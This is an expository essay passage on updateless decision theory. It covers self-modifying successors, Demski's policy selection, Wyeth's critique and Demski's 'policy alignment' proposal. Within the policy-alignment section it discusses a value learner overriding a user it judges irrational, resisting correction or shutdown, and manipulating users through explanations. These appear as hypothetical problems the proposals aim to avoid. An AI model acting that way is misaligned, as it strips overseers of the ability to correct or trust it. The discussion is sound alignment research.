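An agent that can rewrite itself can pick the point from which it chooses its policy. If it follows decision theory X and sees that, by X's standards, it would do better as a different kind of agent, it turns itself into one. Writers on LessWrong call the result *Son of X*. Since the agent can't foresee every problem it will meet, *Disentangling four motivations* describes the change as a commitment about commitments. When the agent later meets a problem, it acts as it would have committed to act if it had known about that problem when it rewrote itself.

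If the AI in the example rewrites itself on Thursday morning, Son of evidential theory pays on Friday but Son of causal theory refuses. If Omega had waited until Thursday afternoon to make its prediction, both would pay. If the AI rewrites itself only on Friday, after computing the digit, neither pays. Self-modification gives an agent no reason to disregard a fact it already knows, so it can't justify paying when an agent is "born into" the problem with the digit in its memory.

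The essay looks for other reasons to choose from an earlier point. An agent that cares about what happens in other worlds might pay after a coin lands tails, even if it has always known how the coin landed. The essay treats such concern as nonsensical for a digit of pi, because there is no world in which the digit is odd. A commenter replied with a chain of three agents. One knows that a digit is odd, a hypothetical one knows that it is even, and a third doesn't know, so it has to take both of the others seriously. If the agent that knows the digit is odd cares about coordinating with the ignorant one, it has an indirect reason to care what the hypothetical one would want. This explains how concern for an impossible world could arise, but it assumes that the informed agent should defer to the ignorant one, which is what the essay asks someone to justify.

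Son of X also offers a way to be updateless about mathematics. An early self with little computing time needs a policy for acting on each result its later self may compute. A program that runs those computations and then acts on the results is such a policy, so the early self can choose a program for its later self to run, which amounts to choosing a successor. An agent that gains computing power and is free to rewrite itself would tend to become updateless about whatever it couldn't compute when it rewrote itself.

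Benson-Tilsen connects this with the small prior, an idea he credits to "Paul", presumably the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The agent never goes back to improve those first beliefs. Suppose that, based on them, it values one program at $60 and another at $50. It runs the first, even if another hour of thought would have reversed the order, and that program determines everything the agent does from then on.

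Every later version of this agent chooses by the same beliefs, so it has little reason to rewrite itself again. But to predict what it will do in a year, its designers would have to understand the program it chose. They didn't write that program, and it may have chosen another in turn. This is why Benson-Tilsen complains that such stability is trivial.

An agent with a small prior chooses its successor when it knows least, even though this is the most important decision it makes. Trusting the original agent's other choices would be a good reason to trust this one equally only if the agent were well informed when it made it.

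### An early market chooses and a later one acts

Demski's 2017 post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the market from *Logical Induction* to define the early self's task more precisely. The agent runs the market for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market for much longer and follows the policy in deciding what to do with the later prices.

Let $P_n$ be the market's prices at stage $n$, when the agent has to act in the $n$th problem of a series. Let $f$ be a slowly growing function such as the logarithm, and let $m = f(n)$ be the early stage. Each policy in the list of candidates $\Pi_n$ is a program that reads $P_n$ and outputs an act. The algorithm is

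$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{p \in \Pi_n} E_m\big[U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and } \text{policy}(x) = p\big],$$

$$\text{policy}_n = \begin{cases} \text{a random member of } \Pi_n & \text{if exploring,} \\ \text{best}_n & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$A(n) = \text{policy}_n(P_n),$$

where $E_m$ is the expected value by the early prices and $A(n)$ is the act.

The first line refers to an unknown problem $x$ because the number $n$ may be too long for the early market to have priced any sentence that mentions it. With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, the agent uses the prices from stage 20 for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. It chooses the policy that looks best at those prices for an unspecified problem in that range, and the policy can use the actual number later.

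The agent occasionally explores by running a randomly chosen policy, at times the early market can't predict. This corrects the agent that argued itself into taking $5 instead of $10, because it eventually takes the $10 while exploring and learns what happens.

The list of candidate policies has to grow slowly. If many are added at once, the market has probably overrated the one with the highest estimate. Traders can profit by betting against all the top-rated policies together, which corrects the estimates, but only if they have time to work out which policies those are. Demski thinks some rate of growth quite likely allows this, though he didn't calculate one.

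When the same digit of pi serves as Omega's coin and shows which envelope to open, the early market can choose the policy "pay Omega, and open the envelope that the later market indicates", but only if it already links the digit to the envelopes and to Omega's payment.

### The agent that simulates its predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor tests whether the early stage comes at the right time. In this version, Demski drops Omega's stronger axioms, because the market's prices come to reflect them anyway, given enough time. Omega consults the market at a stage $g(n)$ before $n$, and puts the million in the opaque box if the prices at that stage give a high enough probability that the agent will take only that box. By stage $n$, the agent can work out exactly what Omega did.

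Let $p$ be the probability, by the early prices, that the million is there if the agent's policy is to take one box, and $q$ the probability if its policy is to take both. Taking one box looks better when

$$p - q > 0.001,$$

because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. There are three possibilities:

| The early market | $p$ and $q$ | Policy chosen | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| hasn't learned that Omega predicts | equal | take both | $1,000 |
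| knows that Omega predicts, but can't yet run Omega's program | far apart | take one box | $1,000,000 |
| has already run Omega's program | equal | take both | $1,000 |

In the middle row, Omega can work out which policy the early market will choose and respond to it. The agent later learns that the million is there and follows its policy anyway. In the bottom row, the agent chooses its policy after learning what Omega did, so it behaves like an updateful agent and finds the box empty. The agent in the top row knows too little to see any reason to leave the $1,000.

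The best policy also depends on how Omega fills the box. If Omega fills it only when the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which adds nearly $50 to its average winnings. If the sum in the box is proportional to Omega's confidence that the agent will take one box, each percentage point is worth $10,000, and the agent does best by always taking one box.

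The market may have no stage that fits the middle row. If it can run Omega's program by stage 25 but doesn't learn that Omega predicts until stage 30, the agent gets $1,000 whichever stage it uses. Demski's results describe what eventually happens over a long series of similar problems, and they don't establish when a particular market will be ready.

A slower $f$ protects the agent from facts that are easier to compute, but also keeps it ignorant for longer. Suppose the market's beliefs become sensible at stage 20. With $f(n) = \log_2 n$, the agent chooses its policies sensibly from about the millionth problem onwards. If the designer takes the logarithm twice, the agent doesn't do so until problem $2^{2^{20}}$, a number with 315,653 digits. Demski calls this a real trade-off, since an agent that pays Omega over easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He describes policy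 selection as "a dirty trick" partly because it gives no guidance on choosing $f$.

Richard Ngo later asked in a comment whether the agent could add another level, using a still earlier market to decide how to use the early one. For problem 1,048,576, the agent would then use the stage 4 prices to decide how to use the stage 20 prices. Martín Soto replied that each extra level gives more protection against learning too much but relies on a less sensible market. He also noted, correctly, that the designer still has to decide how fast $f$ should grow, however many levels there are.

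### What else does policy selection solve?

Policy selection also handles XOR blackmail, in which a reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money. The predictor sends it if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is coming, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no disaster. But the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of disaster. A policy of paying brings the letter in the 99% of cases with no disaster, so its expected cost is $10,990, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing. An agent that uses the early market to compare these policies before any letter arrives chooses to refuse.

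The results are less definite when two such agents play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Demski suggests that each agent might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the market assigns to the other's cooperation, which would push both towards full cooperation. He notes that this isn't stable, since each could gain by cooperating slightly less. The outcome may also depend on how early each agent chooses its policy.

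Policy selection probably still fails on Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5, crossing on purpose is worth 10, and crossing while exploring is worth 0. The argument that turns the agent against crossing goes as follows:

1. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing leads to 0.
2. The best policy by its prices is then to stay put.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
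4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to 0.

A slower $f$ only postpones this, because $f$ keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail. Christiano doubted it in a comment and suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money wants to cross. Demski answered that such a trader would lose its money immediately in a market whose prices jump to certainty when a proof arrives, though he agreed that someone should check this more thoroughly.

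This resembles Son of X because an early self chooses a program and a later self runs it. However, Demski points out that most useful policies are short programs that leave the computation to the later market. One such policy might compare the expected values of the available acts, and another might look up the probability that the other player cooperates. A designer could understand such a policy much more easily than an arbitrary successor, which partly answers Benson-Tilsen's complaint. Demski would have liked the candidates to have a structure that guarantees this.

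He also thinks that no stage gives the one correct picture of a decision problem. Each gives a somewhat different picture, and some are more useful than others. To an outsider, a problem is a set-up into which we can put different agents and see how each fares. An agent inside the problem can recover something like this view by going back to a stage where it didn't know what it would do.

### Being wrong about mathematics forever

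Cole Wyeth is more sceptical about choosing a policy from any early state. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) traces updatelessness to the Bayesian requirement of consistency. Someone whose beliefs contradict one another may accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Updateless decision theory also requires the agent to be consistent with its earlier selves. Wyeth thinks this goes too far, because a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a mistaken belief, and an updateless agent can't rely on updating to correct it.

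After a week of talking with updateless decision theorists, Wyeth found no agreement on how far back an agent should go to choose its policy. The strong view, as he understands it, is that the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before its creation, since others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then know only what it could work out by pure reason. Wyeth doubts this would be safe unless the agent's prior amounted to near-perfect knowledge of our universe. One could defend the strong view by claiming that every mathematically possible universe exists, but he sees no direct reason to believe that, and he expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete the others.

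He finds it more sensible to start shortly after the agent's creation, when it knows the basic facts about the world. The agent could make commitments at that point, but it wouldn't have time to think of them all, so it fills in the rest later by asking what it would have committed to then. Wyeth mainly objects to using the early self's mathematical beliefs to answer that question, because the agent may then "follow a stupid strategy forever" after a single early mistake.

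This isn't true of every mistake. If an early self wrongly believes that a proof will fail, its policy can still say what to do if the proof succeeds. The damage lasts when the agent acts for the sake of a mathematical world that it should have ruled out. Suppose its early beliefs give a 5% probability to some simple arithmetical statement being false, and a minute's thought would have proved it true. Each day Omega asks for $100 if the statement is true, and would have paid $10,000 if it were false. By the early beliefs, a policy of paying is worth

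$$0.05 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.95 \times \$100 = \$405$$

a day. The agent completes the proof a minute later and then pays Omega $36,500 a year for as long as the game lasts. A defender of updatelessness would call this the right price for a bet that looked good beforehand. Wyeth answers that he wouldn't build a robot that way, or act that way himself.

There may be a remedy within updateless theory, such as a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them. Wyeth would be glad to see one, and reports that Scott Garrabrant regards the problem as much like aligning an agent's current self with its past self. Wyeth suggests using evidential decision theory to choose policies based on everything the agent currently knows, which is Son of evidential theory again. An agent that has already proved the statement wouldn't agree to pay Omega over it,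 but it could commit today to paying over digits it hasn't computed. Wyeth expects the agent to do well in any problem like Newcomb's that it anticipated, and thinks this is a reasonable standard.

He admits that the old problem returns if the agent can modify itself freely from the start, because it may do so immediately, when it knows essentially nothing. However, each time it rewrites itself it can use the mathematics it has learned so far, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to change. Even so, the agent may go through a series of increasingly obscure modifications and end up with a policy that nobody understands.

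Wyeth compares letting a newborn agent rewrite itself to handing it a screwdriver, which is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart the agent. In the digit-of-pi example, an AI that rewrote itself on Wednesday could commit to refusing Omega before it had read about the game. The engineers can withhold this ability until Thursday morning, but then they have to know that this is the right time.

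## Should an assistant use the prior of the person it serves?

Engineers who don't trust an AI to choose its policy by its own early beliefs could have it use their beliefs instead. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski proposes something like this, with an AI assistant doing whatever its user would expect to turn out best, by the user's probabilities and values. The user's beliefs then serve as the prior. They look like a good candidate for a thin prior because most people understand money, boxes and what it means to predict someone, but don't know the 10,000th digit of pi.

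### The rule

The post grew out of a conversation with Stuart Armstrong, who had been showing how hard it is to infer human values from behaviour. Demski claimed that an AI could learn someone's utility function, try to maximise it, and still fail to do what that person wanted, and Armstrong challenged him to give examples. Demski had in mind a *value learner*, an AI that takes its values from the user but relies on its own probabilities.

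A policy-aligned assistant takes both from the user. Let $e$ be everything the assistant knows when it acts, and let $R(e) = a$ mean that it does $a$ when it knows $e$. If $P_H$ and $U_H$ are the user's probabilities and utilities, the assistant should choose the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P_H(s \mid R(e) = a)\,U_H(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over complete states of the world. A value learner uses the same formula with its own probabilities, $P_R$, in place of $P_H$. Since an assistant can't read $P_H$ and $U_H$ directly, Demski counts any attempt to approximate the formula as policy alignment.

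The formula conditions the user's probabilities on how the assistant would respond to $e$, but not on $e$ itself. An updateless agent leaves its observation out of the comparison in the same way. It settles conflicts with its later selves by deferring to its initial self, and the assistant settles conflicts with its user by deferring to the user. (Like Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, the formula picks one output for one input. Demski mostly ignores the difference between this and choosing a whole policy.)

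The assistant can still use what it knows, as long as the user would expect good results. A user who considers the assistant's weather forecasts accurate will want it to pack an umbrella whenever it forecasts rain, even if the user hasn't seen the forecast.

### Splitting preferences into beliefs and values

Demski's first reason for the proposal is that we may not be able to separate a person's beliefs from their values by looking at their choices. As we saw, an updateless agent makes the same choices if we double a world's probability and halve the utilities in it. Demski imagines an agent that is devoted to love and can't value anything in a universe where love isn't real. It will seem to ignore evidence that it lives in such a universe. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it thinks such a universe is impossible or doesn't care what happens there.

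Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian Utility*, gives a general version of this. Let $P(A)$ be the probability of an event $A$, let $V(A)$ be the expected utility given $A$, and define $Q(A) = P(A)V(A)$. Then

$$V(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)},$$

so two quantities of the same kind represent the agent's preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had found much the same thing earlier. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) mention his axioms for preferences between events, which guarantee that a ratio of this form exists.

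We can plot each event as a point, with $P$ on the horizontal axis and $Q$ on the vertical one. The better the event, the greater the slope of the line from the origin to its point. If we rotate all the points around the origin, every $P$ and $Q$ changes, but the order of the slopes stays the same as long as every $P$ stays positive. Demski calls this *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*, after Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

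*Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, another post by Demski, illustrates it with a traveller who can take a left or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a village worth 0.5. The traveller gives all four combinations of world and path the same probability. Demski turns the picture by 30 degrees, but a turn of about 27 degrees gives rounder numbers. This smaller turn multiplies the probability of an outcome worth $v$ by $1 - v/2$ and changes its value to $(v + 0.5)/(1 - v/2)$.

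| Outcome | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 3 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.33 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 1.33 |

Going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25 under the old numbers. Going left is worth about 0.86 and going right about 0.22 under the new ones. The traveller goes left in both cases, and would rank any other pair of events the same way under either set of numbers.

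This matters for a value learner, which combines the user's utilities with its own probabilities. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30% chance of Left World, whichever path it takes on the traveller's behalf. If it has learned the old values, going left is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 and going right is worth 0.05, so it goes right. If it has learned the new values, going left is worth 0.90 and going right about 0.83, so it goes left. The traveller's preferences fit both sets of values equally well. A policy-aligned assistant avoids the problem because it pairs the traveller's values with the traveller's probabilities, so it gets the same answer from either split.

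The rotated beliefs still give the two worlds even odds, but under them, someone who goes left should be 71% confident of being in Right World. A commenter asked how a choice could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this is weird, but considers it a counterintuitive result of the axioms rather than a misuse of them. He acknowledged that other axioms, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, rule out rotation, but he regards that as cheating.

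*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* offers him some support. Savage's theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices only if we assume that a given consequence is worth the same in every state of the world. No choice could confirm that assumption, and without it infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

However, choices are not our only guide. Another commenter preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives probabilities from rules for consistent belief before bringing in utility. On that approach, we can reject the rotated beliefs because nothing connects the traveller's path with the kind of world it is in. Rotation is also limited, because in this example it would give a negative probability to any outcome worth more than 2. The argument still shows that an assistant can't separate beliefs from values by watching choices alone, which is a good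 reason to prefer a rule that doesn't require it to.

### Three disagreements

Demski's first example of a conflict is the value learner with a million digits of pi in its prior, which refuses to pay when Omega uses one of those digits as its coin. Its user knows at most a hundred digits, so if Omega uses a later one, the user would want the value learner to pay, as a policy-aligned assistant does. If Omega approaches the user instead, the value learner may try to stop the user from paying, as far as it can without going against the user's other wishes.

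The commenter who had defended refusing found this attitude strange and asked why a user who knows that the assistant knows the digit would want it to pay, when a user who knew the digit wouldn't pay. Demski answered that the bet is attractive only under a prior in which the digit is uncertain, as it is in the user's prior. This is the usual argument for paying, with the user in place of the earlier self. Likewise, in the button problem, an assistant that used the prior of someone who had never seen the proof about Omega would take half the money and get $500.

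In the second example, at the other extreme, an assistant with Solomonoff's prior trades away the Earth to alien Omegas. An assistant that uses its user's prior makes that trade only if the user would approve.

In the third example, neither the assistant nor the user knows more overall, but they disagree about a plan. The assistant's evidence makes the plan look very good, while the user thinks it will probably turn out badly. Nothing depends on what the assistant would have done in other circumstances, and there is no time to test the plan. The value learner carries out the plan, but the policy-aligned assistant does not.

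Suppose the policy-aligned assistant is considering a plan that gains 100 if it works and loses 100 if it fails. The assistant gives the plan a 95% chance of working, so it values the plan at 90. The user gives it 10%, which makes it worth −80. But under the formula, the user assesses the plan as something the assistant would do *when it is this confident*. If the user thinks the assistant would be this confident about 90% of working plans and 20% of failing ones, the assistant's confidence raises the user's probability of success to one in three, and the plan is still a bad bet. If the second figure is 5% instead of 20%, the probability is two in three, and the user would want the plan to go ahead. So the assistant overrides the user's first impression only if the user trusts its judgement enough.

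Demski concedes that a value learner might never get into this position, because it would presumably learn that people want a say in big decisions and could set up safeguards in advance. But a value learner that is confident enough in its plan can always resist people whose opposition it considers irrational. A policy-aligned assistant can think its plan is good and still hold back because its user would want it to. Demski hopes this would make it more *corrigible*, meaning more willing to let people correct it or switch it off, but notes that nothing guarantees it.

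The assistant still needs its own beliefs to work out what the user believes and wants, so differences between its beliefs and the user's could still cause problems. Demski thinks the danger is smaller, because the assistant's beliefs now matter only through its estimate of the user's. If it knows that the user would strongly object to a plan, it won't carry the plan out, however good the plan looks to it. One commenter expected to find cases where policy alignment also goes wrong, and suggested combining the two approaches. The AI would normally maximise human utility by its own beliefs, but would ask for clarification when its choice differed too much from a policy-aligned assistant's.

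### Borrowing the user's ignorance

Policy alignment might also avoid the problem of being updateless about mathematics, though Demski calls this idea very speculative. A person's beliefs already somewhat resemble the thin prior that Benson-Tilsen wanted. Someone who can't compute the 10,000th digit of pi assigns a 50% chance to its being even, but can still follow an explanation of Omega's game. If the assistant uses those beliefs, its designers don't have to decide which mathematical facts to remove.

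The user's beliefs also change, however, because a person who thinks for longer learns more mathematics, just as the market's prices change when it runs for longer. In reply to a comment by Dai, Demski said that he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, which is not entirely. He was unsure whether a person's present probabilities, or the market's prices at any particular stage, contain anything worth locking in forever, and he didn't yet know how to think about this. Someone who adopts the proposal therefore still has to choose the point in the user's life from which to take the prior.

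### Should the assistant buy the winning ticket?

The commenter who defended refusing to pay Omega also objected that policy alignment would waste what the assistant knows. Suppose the assistant has worked out the winning lottery numbers, perhaps by simulating the world, and has no chance to explain this to its user. It should surely buy the ticket, even though the user, who doesn't know about the simulation, would rather it didn't.

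Demski replied that this depends on what the user thinks of the assistant's beliefs about lotteries. A user who considers them reliable will like a policy of buying whenever the assistant is sure, so the assistant buys. A user who considers them unreliable has no reason to want the ticket. Demski doesn't want an AI to act on its own certainty when its user thinks it is deluded, because people would then have to put up with behavior they had good reason to distrust.

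In this case, a user needs only a modest amount of trust in the assistant to want it to buy the ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and the prize is $1 million. A user who thinks the assistant's certainty is justified one time in a hundred values the policy of buying at about $10,000 each time. The assistant declines to buy only if its user puts that chance below one in a million. But a user who has never imagined that an AI could predict a lottery might well put it that low, and would then miss the prize.

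The two also disagreed about what alignment means. The commenter said that if we could magically give an AI the true utility function and a prior that matched the actual universe, we would be done, whether or not the AI could justify itself to anyone. On this view, the only objection to aiming for such an AI is that nobody can build it. Demski thought people would have no reason to trust it, and might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. He wanted an AI to come with a good argument for trusting it. Demski's *Understanding Trust* similarly describes the alignment problem as one of justified trust in AI systems.

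The commenter also concluded from the lottery that probabilities and utilities must differ after all, because information changes an ideal agent's probabilities but not its utilities. This is true, but it doesn't tell us how to separate the two. If the traveller learns that it is in Left World, we can condition the old probabilities or the rotated ones. In both cases, the value of each complete outcome stays fixed and the traveller still goes left.

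### Are people's beliefs good enough?

An obvious worry is that human beliefs are poor. Demski compares this to the complaint that an updateless agent can't learn, though such an agent mostly behaves as if it had updated. The user's prior includes opinions about how to respond to evidence and which methods to trust. Demski imagines a user who states everyday management problems in formal terms and trusts a planning program to solve them. The assistant can then run the program and report answers the user could never have found alone. If the user suspects that the program exploits loopholes in how a problem is stated, the assistant won't use it. Demski says the weakness is that people can be wrong about which programs to trust.

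Another commenter doubted that the assistant could report the answers. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible solutions and the user has no idea which is right. "Tell me the right answer" seems like an excellent act, but "say number 617" has one chance in 1,000 of being correct. If the assistant judges the specific words by the user's present beliefs, it should apparently stay silent. Demski promised to try to prove otherwise. The formula seems to support him, because it evaluates saying "617" when $e$ includes the program having printed 617. A user who trusts the program should expect that answer to be right. But this user needs an opinion about what to do in the particular state $e$.

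That is a lot to ask when no human could interpret some parts of $e$ and the user may never have conceived of some possibilities that matter. Demski suggests searching among compact descriptions of policies, but he isn't satisfied with this idea, because a short program can still be beyond human understanding and it is unclear what would count as a correct description of a policy in terms people can understand.

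The assistant could try to explain. The lottery commenter pointed out that an explanation changes the user's beliefs, so an assistant that acts on whatever the user believes afterwards could manipulate the user. To prevent this, the assistant could decide whether to give an explanation using the beliefs the user held before hearing it. The user would then need to be able to tell in advance which explanations would be honest.

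Human beliefs are probably also incoherent, and Demski accepts that the incoherence isn't limited to mathematics people haven't worked out. Suppose a user gives a project a 70% chance of success when asked about success, but a 50% chance of failure when asked about failure. If success gains 100 and failure loses 150, the project is worth 25 by the first answer and −25 by the second. The assistant has to work out which of the user's beliefs are real and which are mistakes. Value learners have the same difficulty with what people want, so policy alignment doesn't escape the problem Armstrong raised.

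Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that his probabilities contained anything real for an AI to find. He was very confused about what they should be, and might change them completely if someone solved certain philosophical problems. He thought the choice of prior depends mainly on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how much existence each possible world has, a more intelligent AI should find and use the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, the AI should perhaps learn his. Demski replied that someone who recognises this confusion expects good arguments to change their mind. An assistant that used Dai's prior would allow for that, and might spend a good deal of its computing power looking for such arguments.

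### Which prior is the user's?

Demski later raised a harder objection to his own proposal. In the dialogue at the end of his essay on Lizard World, an imaginary critic recommends giving an AI exactly our prior. Demski replies that we don't know exactly what our prior is. The critic then suggests that the AI study people to estimate it.

Suppose people have narrowed the human prior down to $P_1$ or $P_2$, which they consider equally likely. Suppose also that a superintelligent AI could find out which it is, but that an updateless AI that gives each a weight of one half will cause a catastrophe, as judged by $P_1$. If the human prior is $P_1$, people would want the AI to find this out and stop giving weight to $P_2$. The critic agrees that the AI should be updateful about which prior is the human one.

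The commenter who came up with the two envelopes replied to this argument that they couldn't see why an updateless AI would fail, since its policy could depend on what it found out. An example with a drastic act shows when such a policy works. Under $P_1$, the act is worth −100 if the AI does it after finding that the human prior is $P_1$, and 0 otherwise. Under $P_2$, the act is worth 300, but half of that depends on what the AI would do if it found that the human prior was $P_1$. Someone might hold $P_2$ because they believe in a being like the lizards, which rewards the AI's whole policy.

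| The AI acts | Value by $P_1$ | Value by $P_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only if the human prior is $P_2$ | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| only if the human prior is $P_1$ | −100 | 150 | 25 |
| in either case | −100 | 300 | 100 |

The updateless AI follows the policy in the bottom row, so it may become certain that people hold $P_1$ and still do what is bad according to $P_1$. If the full 300 depended only on what the AI does after finding $P_2$, the policy in the second row would average 150, and the AI would act on what it had found. So the commenter is right about ordinary hypotheses but not about nosy ones, as with the puppies and rainbows. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski confirmed that he sees the two problems as one. If we treat a person's true values as a fact about the world, uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about which prior is correct.

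An assistant would therefore have to update about which prior its user has, and use that prior updatelessly for everything else. It may not be able to separate the two. Suppose the user looks up the 10,000th digit of pi on Tuesday. The assistant should pay Omega according to the user's beliefs on Monday, but refuse according to the user's beliefs on Tuesday. It could know exactly what the user believed on both days and still not know which beliefs to use. In the dialogue, Demski comes to think that "uncertainty about our own beliefs" is slightly the wrong description, and that we are unsure which beliefs we endorse.

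## Can an updateless agent still learn?

People who are still working out which beliefs they endorse expect to improve on their current ones, but an updateless agent always judges its policies by the prior it started with. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with a game meant to make this look like a mistake.

### The same coin every week

Omega plays counterfactual mugging with an agent, the coin lands tails, and the agent hands over $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same toss. It will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid after tails.

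Suppose the agent can afford this and values every dollar equally. To keep the totals finite, let each week count 1% less than the one before, so that an endless series of equal payments is worth 100 times the first. Under the prior, paying every week is worth 100 × $4,950, or $495,000, and refusing every week is worth nothing. Paying in some weeks and refusing in others falls in between, so the updateless agent always pays. One commenter noted that the game is much like a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

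Demski suspects that many readers will start to doubt whether the agent should keep paying. Heads may feel like a real possibility for the first few weeks, but after a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never came about. For readers who would happily keep paying, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, and Omega cites the same digit every week.

Dai commented that the updateless agent's behaviour in the repeated game seemed fine to him. Another commenter would pay every week in the coin version but leaned towards never paying in the digit version, because a universe with a different digit might contradict other things they had observed. Demski later conceded that the example convinces only people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World makes a similar point more persuasively.

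The game is also an unusual example of a failure to learn, because the agent knows from the first week that the coin landed tails and discovers nothing relevant afterwards. It never uses that knowledge to reduce the weight it gives to the heads world, and Demski wants to describe an agent that eventually does so.

### Two conditions

Let $P_0$ be the agent's prior, and let $P_n$ be the probabilities it would have after conditioning on everything it observed up to time $n$. Demski defines two conditions:

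- **Learning-UDT:** for every $n$ there is a time $t_n$ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to $P_n$.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time $t$, the agent follows the updateless rule with $P_{f(t)}$ as its prior, where $f$ never decreases and grows without bound.

Learning-UDT requires every decision after $t_0$ to be best by the original prior and, over time, by more and more of the later ones as well. An agent therefore can't follow each prior for a while and then drop it. No agent can meet this requirement in the repeated mugging, because paying every week is best by $P_0$, but refusing every week is best once the agent has conditioned on tails.

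If Omega tosses a new coin each week, an ordinary updateless agent satisfies Learning-UDT by always paying. Under $P_5$, the first five tosses are settled and the later ones are still open, so from week 6 onwards paying is best under both $P_5$ and $P_0$. The same is true of any other $P_n$ from week $n+1$ onwards.

Demski says in a footnote that a completely updateful agent, which uses $P_n$ at time $n$, would also obey Learning-UDT. Read strictly, the condition seems to exclude this agent. With a new coin each week, it sees each result before deciding and always refuses to pay, and refusing is never best by $P_0$. Demski has slower learning in mind anyway, and wants an agent that learns to pay when the coins are independent.

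Eventual Learning allows the priors to disagree, because the agent follows only one of them at a time. The agent can therefore pay Omega for a while and then stop. A completely updateful agent also meets this condition, with $f(t) = t$, so $f$ must lag behind $t$ for the agent to be updateless about anything. The rule resembles Demski's earlier proposal, in which an early market chooses a policy for a later one, except that the agent ignores recent observations instead of recent computations.

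### When does the agent stop paying?

Let $f(t)$ be half of $t$, rounded down, and suppose the agent sees the coin land tails in week 10. That week it uses its beliefs from week 5, when the toss was still open, so it pays. It keeps paying each week through week 19, when it uses its beliefs from week 9. In week 20 it uses its beliefs from week 10, which include the result, and from then on it refuses. By then it has paid ten times, for a total of $1,000.

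With this schedule, a result that the agent learns in week $s$ costs it $s$ payments. Other schedules are quicker or slower:

| Schedule $f(t)$ | Payments if it sees tails in week 10 | Payments if it sees tails in week 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| $t - 10$, but never below 0 | 10 | 10 |
| $t/2$, rounded down | 10 | 100 |
| $\log_2 t$, rounded down | 1,014 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

If Omega tosses a new coin every week, an agent with any of the last three schedules pays every time, because the beliefs it uses are always too old to include the latest toss. It also stops obeying the lizards once those beliefs include the fact that it is on Earth.

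An agent with the halving schedule disagrees with its later self. In week 19 it still treats the outcome of the toss as uncertain, so it wants to keep paying forever, but it knows it will refuse the following week. The schedule also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the agent would stop in week 20 even if Omega had offered $10 million a week instead of $10,000.

Demski doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn in a way that seems bad. When a commenter objected that he wanted two incompatible things, Demski answered that an agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, gaining some of the benefits of updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any one world. The commenter replied that each decision still has to be either updateful or updateless. Both are right, since Demski's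 compromise concerns a series of decisions.

### Limiting how worlds affect one another

A designer could instead keep the updateless rule and choose a prior under which the agent still learns. Demski uses the term *cross-branch entanglement* for cases where events in one possible world depend on what the agent does in another. A coin toss entangles the heads world with one decision if Omega tosses a new coin each week, but with infinitely many if Omega reuses a single toss forever.

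We could assume that such entanglements are *bounded*, so that a world the agent has ruled out can depend on only a limited number of its later decisions. If the limit is 50, the agent in the repeated mugging believes that at most 50 of its payments could earn it anything after heads. It makes those payments and refuses the rest, so it eventually agrees with the updateful agent.

The imaginary critic in Demski's essay points out that this agent has to disbelieve what Omega tells it. The critic objects that, unless reality also limits entanglements, Demski is advising people to be delusional. Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid the repeated mugging, but offers two defences of the assumption in a footnote.

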